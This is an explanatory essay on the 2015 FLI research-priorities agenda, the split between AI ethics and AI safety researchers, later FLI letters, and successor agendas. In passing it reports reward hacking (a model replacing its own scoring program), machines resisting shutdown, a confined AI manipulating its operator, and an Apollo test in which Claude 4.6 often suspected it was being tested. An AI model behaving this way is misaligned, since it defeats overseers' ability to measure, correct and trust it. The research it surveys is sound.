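Others expect slower change. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). They answered before the autumn's breakthroughs, and their milestone is much broader than replacing AI researchers, so both they and those who expect faster change could be right.

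In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones, and think that people and organisations will adapt too slowly for capability alone to determine the pace of change. This gap matters for an intelligence explosion because a machine can check a proof in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether somebody chose the right experiment. Slow adaptation would do less to delay an explosion inside a single company, which can use its own models for research without anyone else's permission. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the time between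 one improvement and the next will be the best evidence of whether Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right.

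## Why were present-day and long-term concerns put in one document?

The drafters could have written two agendas, one on car crashes and lost jobs and the other on machines that improve themselves. Few people in 2015 worked on both subjects. Combining the subjects helped win signatures, but researchers who study today's harms and those who fear superintelligence have since mostly worked separately.

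### How the halves fit together

The long-term half reuses the four computer-science headings of the near-term half. Russell and colleagues open long-term verification with "Reprising the themes of short-term research". They treat long-term validity as the same problem with higher stakes, since a powerful system that meets its requirements but still misbehaves does more harm. Under security, they add attacks from "within" a system to the familiar attacks from outside. They use the phrase "meaningful human control" first for weapons, then for cars, and finally for systems that might avoid being switched off. An engineer who agrees that a car's software needs checking can therefore see the self-improving machine as a harder version of the same problem.

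Present-day and long-term concerns are connected in the case of validity. A vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt to collect it again and a language model that replaces its own scoring program both exploit a badly chosen measure of success. The connection is weakest for control. Better-timed warnings can help a driver take over from a self-driving car, which has no reason to resist, but they would not help with a machine that had a reason to resist.

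The drafters mixed their sources in a similar way. Of the 85 numbered references, they first cite 50 in the introduction and the near-term half, and none of those comes from MIRI. They first cite the other 35 in the long-term half:

| Sources first cited in the long-term half | Number |
|---|---|
| MIRI technical reports | 6 |
| Workshop papers that share authors with those reports | 2 |
| Works by Bostrom, Omohundro, Bill Hibbard and Roman Yampolskiy, who had all written about the dangers of very capable AI | 7 |
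| Conventional papers on reasoning, game theory and machine learning, three of them by Russell | 9 |
| Newspaper stories about Rutherford and Woolley | 2 |
| Others | 9 |

One sentence on the theory of reasoning cites ten of these, including a 1987 paper by Horvitz, a 1995 paper by Russell and a co-author, three MIRI reports from 2014 and an undergraduate thesis from Arizona State University.

### Which motives are on record

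The drafters never explain why they covered both subjects in one document, but two motives are on record. Tegmark hoped that people who disagreed about superintelligence would support the same research. The drafters also thought that work on today's systems would help with later ones. For example, they wrote that if engineers learn to combine guarantees about a system's parts, even very large systems could have some guarantees. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly wrote that progress now would "lay the foundations we need for the bigger changes that lie ahead".

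The drafters may have wanted to make the study of superintelligence respectable, but this is only an inference. AI researchers had long avoided the subject, and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote in 2010 that they worried it would "risk losing our respectability". Citing MIRI beside Horvitz, after several pages of ordinary engineering, would have reduced that worry whether or not anyone intended it. But the drafters may simply have believed that the problems were related, in which case they would have written much the same document.

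In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who works on global catastrophic risks, openly recommended such a strategy. He suggested leading with near-term problems because AI researchers and policymakers find them more interesting. Some people who came to care about AI's present effects on society might then come to care about future generations, and the habit of caring might also last until advanced AI arrived. Baum does not discuss the 2015 agenda, so his article shows how one sympathetic outsider thought, not what the drafters intended.

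### What each group gained and lost

A single document combined Musk's money, which came through people who feared superintelligence, with the credibility of researchers who doubted the danger, such as Selman. The shared headings also gave sceptics useful work, because someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still study how to verify a neural network, and the results might help even if that forecast was wrong.

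Combining the two sets of concerns had drawbacks for both groups. A reader who saw that the president of AAAI had signed could easily assume that he feared superintelligence, so the speculative second half of the agenda gained some unearned authority from the modest first half. People who cared about jobs or privacy saw the headlines focus on killer machines instead, as Krakovna complained at the time. Either group could reasonably feel that the other was using its reputation.

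The near-term half also left out discrimination by algorithms, the subject that would soon matter most to critics of AI. The drafters mention race, class and gender only in connection with jobs. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times that warnings by people such as Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars" and were a distraction from the sexism and racism that people were building into algorithms. Crawford was probably thinking partly of Musk's gift to FLI. An agenda that covered biased algorithms might not have satisfied her, but it would have given researchers like her a reason to see it as theirs.

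### Attempts to bring the camps together

Baum called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and attributed their disagreement to different values. Futurists often argue that future lives count as much as present ones and that there could be vastly more of them. On that view, racial bias in today's criminal sentencing matters less than a machine that might end civilisation. Baum found it ironic that this conclusion starts from the same principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias. He proposed instead to distinguish people who build AI for its own sake from people who want it to benefit society, a group that includes both presentists and futurists.

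Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also called the split a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. ÓhÉigeartaigh had defended the letter in 2015, and the paper cites the agenda. They argued that people worried about the long term should look at today's research directions and policies, which could affect what happens later. They added that people working on today's problems could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

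*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. The 2015 letter fits this description well, since Bostrom and Etzioni could both sign it without having to give their reasons for wanting the research.

### What do "near" and "long" mean?

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels themselves caused some of the trouble because they mix four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain they are, and how extreme they might be. Sorting a few of the agenda's questions this way, very roughly, shows the difficulty:

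| Question in the agenda | AI it assumes | Reach of the effects | Certainty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable when a self-driving car crashes? | Expected soon | Years | High | Moderate |
| How should AI surveillance fit with privacy? | Existing | Perhaps generations | Fairly high | Severe |
| Could autonomous weapons start an "accidental" war? | Expected soon | Perhaps generations | Low | Extreme |
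| Can people switch off a machine that surpasses them? | Far more advanced | Perhaps permanent | Low | Extreme |

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" puts its questions about car crashes and accidental wars under "short-term", and its question about switching off a superior machine under "long-term". But the question about accidental wars has more in common with the one about switching off a machine than with the one about car crashes, because a war started by autonomous weapons and a takeover by a machine are both unlikely catastrophes.

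Prunkl and Whittlestone also warned that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" could lead researchers to neglect whatever fell in between. The agenda has such a gap between its near-term half, which covers special-purpose systems such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and its long-term half, which covers systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The language models of the early 2020s fit neither half, because they could discuss almost anything but made elementary mistakes.

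Shorter forecasts have since made the labels "near-term" and "long-term" even less apt. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that in 2020 the most ambitious analysis of the time put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024 many experts were speaking of less than ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping the term "long-term". The argument is stronger now, because a near-term question from 2015 and a long-term one may be settled in the same year. Britain hopes to have its rules on responsibility for self-driving cars working in 2027, when the AI Futures Project also expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

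### The quarrel of 2023

By then people usually called the two camps AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers study harms such as bias, lost privacy and misinformation, while safety researchers focus on accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with very capable systems. Their disagreement became an open quarrel in March 2023, when FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

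The near-term sections of the 2015 agenda had reassured sceptics. The 2023 pause letter also mixed the two kinds of concern, but it met a different response. Its signatories warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and they cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. The citation provoked Bender, Gebru and Mitchell, who attacked the letter. Mitchell said that it treated questionable ideas as given and served the priorities of FLI's supporters. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023) name several other critics of the pause letter and of the statement on extinction risk that followed in May, including Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation.

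In June 2023, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell publicly debated Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. All but Mitchell had signed the 2015 letter, which did not require signatories to take a position on that question.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the pause letter, found the quarrel between ethics and safety researchers less symmetrical than expected. Ethics researchers often asked safety researchers to stop talking about extinction, but few safety researchers made a similar request. He admits to being mainly on the safety side, and a community that is getting the attention has less reason to complain about how attention is divided. He also advised safety researchers to stop appealing to the interests of people thousands of years from now, because the case for safety work can be made without them if the danger is only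 years away.

Some critics reject any alliance with safety researchers. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that these researchers share intellectual roots with people who want to build AI as fast as possible, and will join them once they think the technical problem is solved. Company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement and kept building AI give this argument some support. It is less convincing about people like Bengio, who has since campaigned for a ban.

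### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Häggström points out that attention need not be a fixed quantity. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on AI's dangers, 80 about present harms and 20 about superintelligence. If superintelligence grows to half the coverage and the total stays the same, coverage of present harms falls by 30 articles. If the total rises above 160, coverage of present harms grows despite its smaller share. So whether concern about superintelligence distracts from present harms depends on what people and institutions do.

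*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test of whether talk of existential risk draws concern away from present harms. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Across the experiments, people remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

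This is good evidence that a frightening headline does not distract readers from present harms. But Crawford's complaint was about money and conferences, and others worry about regulators' time. These can be scarce even if public concern is not, and an online experiment cannot measure them. Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose during 2023, after the pause letter. However, ChatGPT was drawing people to AI topics in general that year, so nobody can tell how much ethics would have gained without the talk of extinction.

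The influence may be stronger in the other direction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and tested messages on the public, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement. They say people become more concerned when they hear about unemployment, damaged relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners against superintelligence need present-day concerns more than the people who study those concerns need the campaigners. That would support Baum's advice and explain why ethics researchers might feel used.

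### How little the two fields cite each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured the distance between the literatures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. They found that 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns, and the researchers checked a sample:

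| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 95.4 per cent |
| Sets both fields' concerns side by side | 72 |
| Works on a problem the fields share | 59 |
| Attacks the other field's approach | 32 |

The 95.4 per cent figure overstates the hostility, because most papers in any field are narrow. A paper testing whether an image classifier withstands noise has no obvious reason to discuss algorithmic injustice. The researchers' own scores also agreed only moderately with the model's until they reviewed the disagreements. The most telling result is that ethics papers attacked the safety approach more than four times as often as the reverse, which fits Häggström's impression, although they did so in only 1.5 per cent of cases.

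Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences stayed within either safety or ethics. They also emphasise that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so this concentration mostly reflects how scientific networks look in general. The fields are also less closed than the collaboration figure suggests, because about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both.

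In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample, 31 per cent of the papers on problems shared by the two fields deal with moral reasoning, three times the rate among papers that ignore the other field. None of the papers on shared problems deals with resistance to attacks, which is the subject of a fifth of the others. In the agenda's terms, the two fields overlap on validity, which involves deciding what goals a system should have, and hardly at all on security.

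Research on the agenda's topics split by subject rather than between its short-term and long-term halves. Safety researchers took up the computer science in both halves, so work on noisy images and work on self-improving agents now belong to one field. Questions about law, privacy and inequality went mostly to other people. The drafters had repeated only the computer-science headings in the long-term half, and those subjects stayed together.

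### FLI's later letters

FLI kept trying to combine the two kinds of concern, but it stopped asking only for research:

| Date | What the signatories wanted | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research | Both, in the attached agenda |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on the largest training runs | Both, as reasons for the pause |
| October 2023 | Three US policies, in a letter written with the youth group Encode Justice | Both, and the title mentions "Present Harms and Emerging Threats" |
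| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence, for now | Mostly long-term |
| March 2026 | Over 30 principles for companies and lawmakers | Both |

The pause letter did not lead to a pause. It had collected 31,810 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count, nearly three times as many as the 2015 letter, though its signatories were demanding much more.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the closest successor to the agenda. Its principles include a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, working off-switches, protection for children, control over personal data, shared prosperity and liability for developers. Participants drafted it in New Orleans in January 2026, and Tegmark helped to coordinate the project, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. In a poll published with the declaration,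 73 per cent of 1,004 likely American voters wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe, which suggests that the two concerns are about equally popular.

The endorsers include Bengio and Russell, but also the Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers. Whittaker endorsed it too, less than three years after calling existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". She may not have changed her mind. Someone can want to stop the race to superintelligence because it concentrates power in a few companies, without believing that AI will escape human control.

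The coalition had to give up other supporters to get this far. The founders of DeepMind could sign the 2015 letter without harming their company, but the declaration calls for criminal penalties for some executives, and no head of a leading AI company is among its prominent endorsers. The declaration still has no principle on algorithms that discriminate, which Crawford had complained about ten years earlier.

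## How much of today's research did the agenda foresee or cause?

As of late 2026, 12 of the 24 priorities that Russell and colleagues listed are large fields of work, nine are small fields and three have stalled. A large field has at least three of the following: a regular conference, competition or diplomatic meeting; sizeable funding from governments, companies or foundations; a steady flow of papers; and laws or official rules. A small field has one or two of these, and a stalled priority has only occasional papers. Only work connected with AI counts.

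| Priority | Signs in 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which jobs machines will take | Meetings, money, papers | Large |
| Spotting markets that AI will disrupt | Papers | Small |
| Softening the harm to workers | Money, papers | Small |
| Better measures than GDP | Papers | Small |
| Liability for self-driving cars | Meetings, papers, rules | Large |
| Trade-offs between injury and property damage | Papers, rules | Small |
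| Autonomous weapons | Meetings, papers, rules | Large |
| Privacy | All four | Large |
| Duties of computer scientists | Meetings, papers, rules | Large |
| Choosing and judging AI policies | All four | Large |
| Proofs about ordinary software | Meetings, money, papers | Large |
| Proofs about trained networks | Meetings, papers | Small |
| Systems that meet their requirements but misbehave | Meetings, money, papers | Large |
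| Security | Meetings, money, papers | Large |
| Handing control between people and machines | Papers, rules | Small |
| Verifying systems that rewrite themselves | Occasional papers | Stalled |
| Tying formal requirements to the physical world | Money, papers | Small |
| How learned concepts carry over to new situations | Meetings, money, papers | Large |
| Foundations of reasoning and decision | Occasional papers | Stalled |
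| Giving machines people's values | Meetings, money, papers | Large |
| Containers | Meetings, money, papers | Large |
| Systems that accept shutdown | Papers | Small |
| Goals that limit an agent's power and resources | Occasional papers | Stalled |
| Intelligence explosion | Money, papers | Small |

The last nine rows cover the long-term half of the agenda. Several grades are close calls. The grades measure activity, so a large field may be no closer to an answer. For example, governments meet regularly about autonomous weapons but have no treaty.

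### Which questions lasted?

Nine of the 15 near-term priorities are large fields, compared with three of the nine long-term ones. Some of the near-term successes took little foresight, because privacy, computer security and software proofs were established subjects before 2015. The list was also so long and broad that some of its subjects were bound to grow. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by staff at the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the version that FLI sent to grant applicants "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations".

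The agenda's better guesses were about fields that were tiny in 2015. One was the study of how a machine's concepts carry over to new situations, which is now a standard topic in machine learning. Research on containing AI systems and on teaching machines people's values also grew from a handful of papers.

Four of the nine long-term priorities (self-rewriting systems, the foundations of reasoning, shutdown and limited goals) mostly assumed an agent that pursues an explicit goal or acts on proofs. None of them became a large field, and three stalled. The other five make sense for any capable system, including a trained network whose goals nobody wrote down, and three of them are now large fields. With so few cases, this could be luck. If the three large fields had been spread at random among the nine priorities, the chance of all three falling in that group of five would have been 10 in 84,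 or 12 per cent.

Researchers still work on most of the concerns behind these four priorities, but with different methods. For example, they now study whether AI systems resist shutdown mainly by running trained models and observing their behavior. Few still try to write a utility function that makes an agent indifferent to being shut down.

FLI's longer list, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, gives a good idea of the machines its contributors had in mind. It proposed studying how "existing real-world general AI architectures such as OpenCog and Sigma" could fail. Both projects tried to build general intelligence by combining hand-designed parts, and neither led to the systems of 2026. The next question, a better guess, was how the "instability" that lets tiny changes fool a network would affect agents trained by reinforcement learning.

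The kind of machine does not explain every grade. Research on proofs about trained networks concerns the right machines but is still a small field because the proofs are so difficult. The design of the machine hardly matters for most of the legal and economic questions. Research on liability and privacy probably grew because courts and regulators had cases to decide, whereas there is no deadline for replacing GDP.

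### What the drafters left out

Six subjects that are important today are missing from the agenda or barely appear in it:

| Subject | In the agenda | In the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Nothing | Reading a machine's beliefs and goals from outside, to catch it deceiving people |
| Biased decisions | One clause, on income inequality along lines of race, class and gender | The same clause |
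| Persuasion and fakes | Nothing | A confined AI that manipulates its operator |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | A mention of "test-beds" | An alarm tied to a measure of general ability |
| Competition between laboratories | Nothing | Whether rival projects would have more accidents because none wants to lose |
| Language models | Only recent successes in translation and question answering | The same |

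Interpretability is probably missing from the agenda because the drafters pictured a machine made of separate modules, whose goals an engineer could look up. It became urgent when companies began training single large networks, because nobody knows where the goals are in such a network or whether it has any.

The agenda's omission of biased decisions by computer programs is harder to explain. Computer scientists had been publishing on how to stop programs from discriminating since at least 2008, and the agenda covered other legal and ethical questions that were no more pressing.

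The survey was more prescient about deception. It asked whether researchers could test an AI in a virtual environment "that doesn't reveal that it's a virtual environment", which is now a practical problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model raised the possibility that it was being tested so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment.

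The survey's last section, "Policy and Collaboration", discusses collaboration only between research communities. Cooperation between countries comes up only among the questions on forecasting, where the contributors ask what would make it likely. Such cooperation was a main theme in Singapore, where the contributors compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but share safety information.

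### Two later agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known successor to the 2015 agenda. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was then at Google Brain, and his five co-authors worked there or at Stanford, Berkeley or OpenAI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference in April 2025, and an edition published about a year later describes Apollo's tests.

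| | Agenda (2015) | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Singapore Consensus (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | Economy; law and ethics; verification; validity; security; control | Side effects; reward hacking; scalable oversight; safe exploration; distributional shift | Risk assessment; development; control |
| Machines assumed | Agents, often made of separate modules | Agents and classifiers that learn from data or rewards | General-purpose models and the agents built on them |
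| Economics and law | Included | Supported, but left to others | Policy research excluded |
| Superintelligence | Half of the document | Avoided as needlessly speculative | Included |

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot, similar to the agenda's vacuum cleaner. They sorted accidents by where the mistake happens. If designers choose the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase to finish sooner (a side effect) or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The objective may be right but impractical to check often (scalable oversight). Or the robot may learn badly. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket during training (unsafe exploration), or use harsh factory chemicals in an office because it trained in a factory (distributional shift).

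In the agenda's terms, a wrong objective is a wrong requirement ψ, and distributional shift is a false assumption φ. Scalable oversight was the main addition. It concerns cases where people can recognise good work but don't have time to check all of it. If a robot does 10,000 jobs a day and someone can inspect 100, the robot has to learn from a guess about the other 99 per cent. Companies that train language models on human ratings have the same problem.

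Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem and openly discussed ideas that would not work. One idea was to penalise an agent for having influence, measured by how much information its choices can carry into the world. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent either presses it or does not. An agent followed by somebody writing down its every move would count as extremely influential. The penalty might also lead an agent to smash a vase to lose the option of breaking it later. Difficulties like these help explain why research on limited goals stalled.

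Other researchers soon reused these headings. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents simple test environments for side effects, safe exploration, distributional shift and a version of reward hacking. It also covers interruption by a person, which is closer to what the drafters meant by control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 work "landmark" and lists its five problems as the problems of AI safety.

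The 2015 agenda had little visible effect on the content of *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues cite the letter and the agenda in one paragraph on earlier calls for safety research, and note that the agenda discusses accidents more briefly than they do. In the same paragraph, they credit informal posts by two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, as inspiration. They also write that formal verification, one of the agenda drafters' main hopes, was often not feasible for modern machine learning.

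The link with the 2025 Singapore Consensus is much more direct. Russell and Tegmark sat on its eight-member planning committee with Bengio, who had signed the letter. Richard Mallah, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Steinhardt were among the contributors. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes verification from validation with the agenda's two questions, "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Engineers had used those questions for decades, so the match is weak evidence of influence. But the Singapore Consensus also justifies its work with the same 1994 sentence by Weld and Etzioni about society rejecting unsafe agents, which was very probably taken from the agenda.

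The 2025 Singapore Consensus uses "validation" for what the 2015 drafters called "validity", and uses "validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers needed a word for this because they now spend so much effort on testing finished models. The Consensus's contributors also say that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have, so in practice work on alignment concerns behaviour.

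The 2026 edition still excluded policy research, but it added a fourth heading, "societal resilience", because preventing harm had not been enough. This heading covers subjects such as incident reporting and faster repair of software flaws. The edition also made the intelligence explosion a research priority, including the questions of how plausible and how close an unmanageable one is.

### From the grants to the papers

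The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received nearly 300 applications for its grants, requesting almost $100 million in total. According to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), FLI chose 37 teams and planned to give them $7 million. This was about one applicant in eight and 7 per cent of the money requested. The average grant was about $190,000, which might employ one junior researcher for two or three years.

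FLI funded projects nearly as varied as the agenda. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford studied how AI systems could learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Heather Roff studied human control of weapons, and MIRI studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. A new centre at Oxford and Cambridge worked on AI policy. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions, a kind of interpretability that the drafters had not listed.

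FLI's money helped fund two important papers. One was the Berkeley paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the contributors in Singapore still cited ten years later as a way for machines to learn goals that people have not fully specified. The other was *Concrete Problems*, where Christiano's grant supported his share of the work. But he was one of six authors, and the two lead authors worked for Google, so the paper would very likely have appeared without the grant, perhaps in a weaker form.

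FLI also worked in less direct ways. Conn's review of 2015 mentions dinners that brought grant winners together with other researchers, a booth at one machine-learning conference and a symposium at another. It describes Metaculus, a forecasting website that FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre launched, as "something of an offshoot of FLI". The survey had asked which methods produce the best forecasts of AI, and Metaculus is now a common source of AI forecasts.

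### How the letter influenced a funder

GiveWell left an unusually clear record of how the letter affected it. Its staff had known the arguments about advanced AI for years. They had talked to Jaan Tallinn in 2011, and in early 2014 to Tom Mitchell, Russell and Tom Dietterich, who all signed the letter a year later. They were puzzled that mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with the subject. When they heard about the San Juan conference, they paused their inquiry and attended it.

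They admitted that they did not know what the signatures meant, but either of two readings favoured spending money. If signatories wanted research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so, which was also a reason to prepare. The argument is not circular, because a well-reasoned refusal by the same people would have counted against the danger. GiveWell had looked for arguments against the danger and found them largely unconvincing.

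The Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell, contributed about $1.2 million to FLI's grants and later became the largest charitable funder of AI safety. In 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley, nearly as much as all 37 FLI grants combined. The conference and the letter probably sped up its move into AI safety but did not start it, because Open Philanthropy was already looking into the field.

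Amodei and Steinhardt advised GiveWell on the subject. Both had taken part in a discussion of MIRI's strategy in 2013, more than a year before the letter. In August 2015 their research suggestions included making systems robust to changes of context and making the systems' decisions easier for people to understand. Both had therefore come to the subject independently of the letter before they helped write the most influential later agenda.

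### Rival causes

FLI has made large claims for its conference. Conn (2015) writes in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of the year, "but that all changed quickly". Her own report of the December symposium is more mixed. Yann LeCun, who had signed the letter, did not want to spend time on human-level AI because he thought it was so distant. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu compared worrying about it to worrying about travel to Alpha Centauri. Ng was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to do so himself. The letter had made it easier to approve of such work in public without taking part in it.

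Conn lists other events of the year, including the growing popularity of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a $15 million grant for a research centre on the future of intelligence, and the launch of OpenAI. The book's influence is hard to separate from the letter's because the book helped bring about the letter. Musk recommended the book on Twitter five months before the conference, the drafters cited it repeatedly, and the contributors to the survey thanked Bostrom for it. Without the book, Musk might not have made his gift, and perhaps there would have been no letter.

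Progress in deep learning probably influenced what people studied more than the agenda or FLI's grants did. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) opens with recent successes in vision, video games and Go, and argues that safety problems matter more as agents become more complex and autonomous. Better systems also gave researchers something to experiment on. Company money then determined where most of the work happened. The $1 billion promised to OpenAI was more than 140 times FLI's grants, though only a small part of it was for safety.

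ChatGPT brought far more people into the field after 2022. Suppose that the number of safety researchers doubled every two years, and that the letter brought the start forward by one year. The field would then be 41 per cent larger at any later date, with, say, 1,410 people instead of 1,000. If ChatGPT attracted another 10,000, the difference would shrink to less than 4 per cent. GiveWell's staff raised this objection in 2015, writing that others might do the most important work once the risks were closer, making early efforts redundant. They replied that early work might still shape a field for decades. Christiano's career supports that reply, since the method of training on human ratings that he helped to develop became standard before the newcomers arrived.

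### How to tell the causes apart

Citation counts would not settle how much influence the agenda had. It is one of about 170 references in *Concrete Problems*, and a count would give it the same credit as the posts that *Concrete Problems* names as its inspiration. Someone persuaded by a conversation in San Juan might never cite the letter.

Safety papers as a share of all machine-learning papers would be a more useful measure than the number of safety papers. If deep learning had only enlarged the whole field, the number would have risen after 2015 but the share would not. A jump in the share only after 2022 would suggest that ChatGPT was the cause. The share could not separate the letter's effect from that of Bostrom's book, which came out only six months earlier. That would require asking researchers who entered AI safety in 2015 and 2016 what brought them in, and preferably checking their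 answers against old emails and grant proposals.

The effect of the grants is the easiest to test. FLI turned down about 260 proposals, some of which must have come close to succeeding. If the teams that narrowly missed out published as much on safety over the next five years as those that narrowly won, the money made little difference. Most of those papers are already public, so the test mainly needs the reviewers' ranking, which FLI may not have kept.
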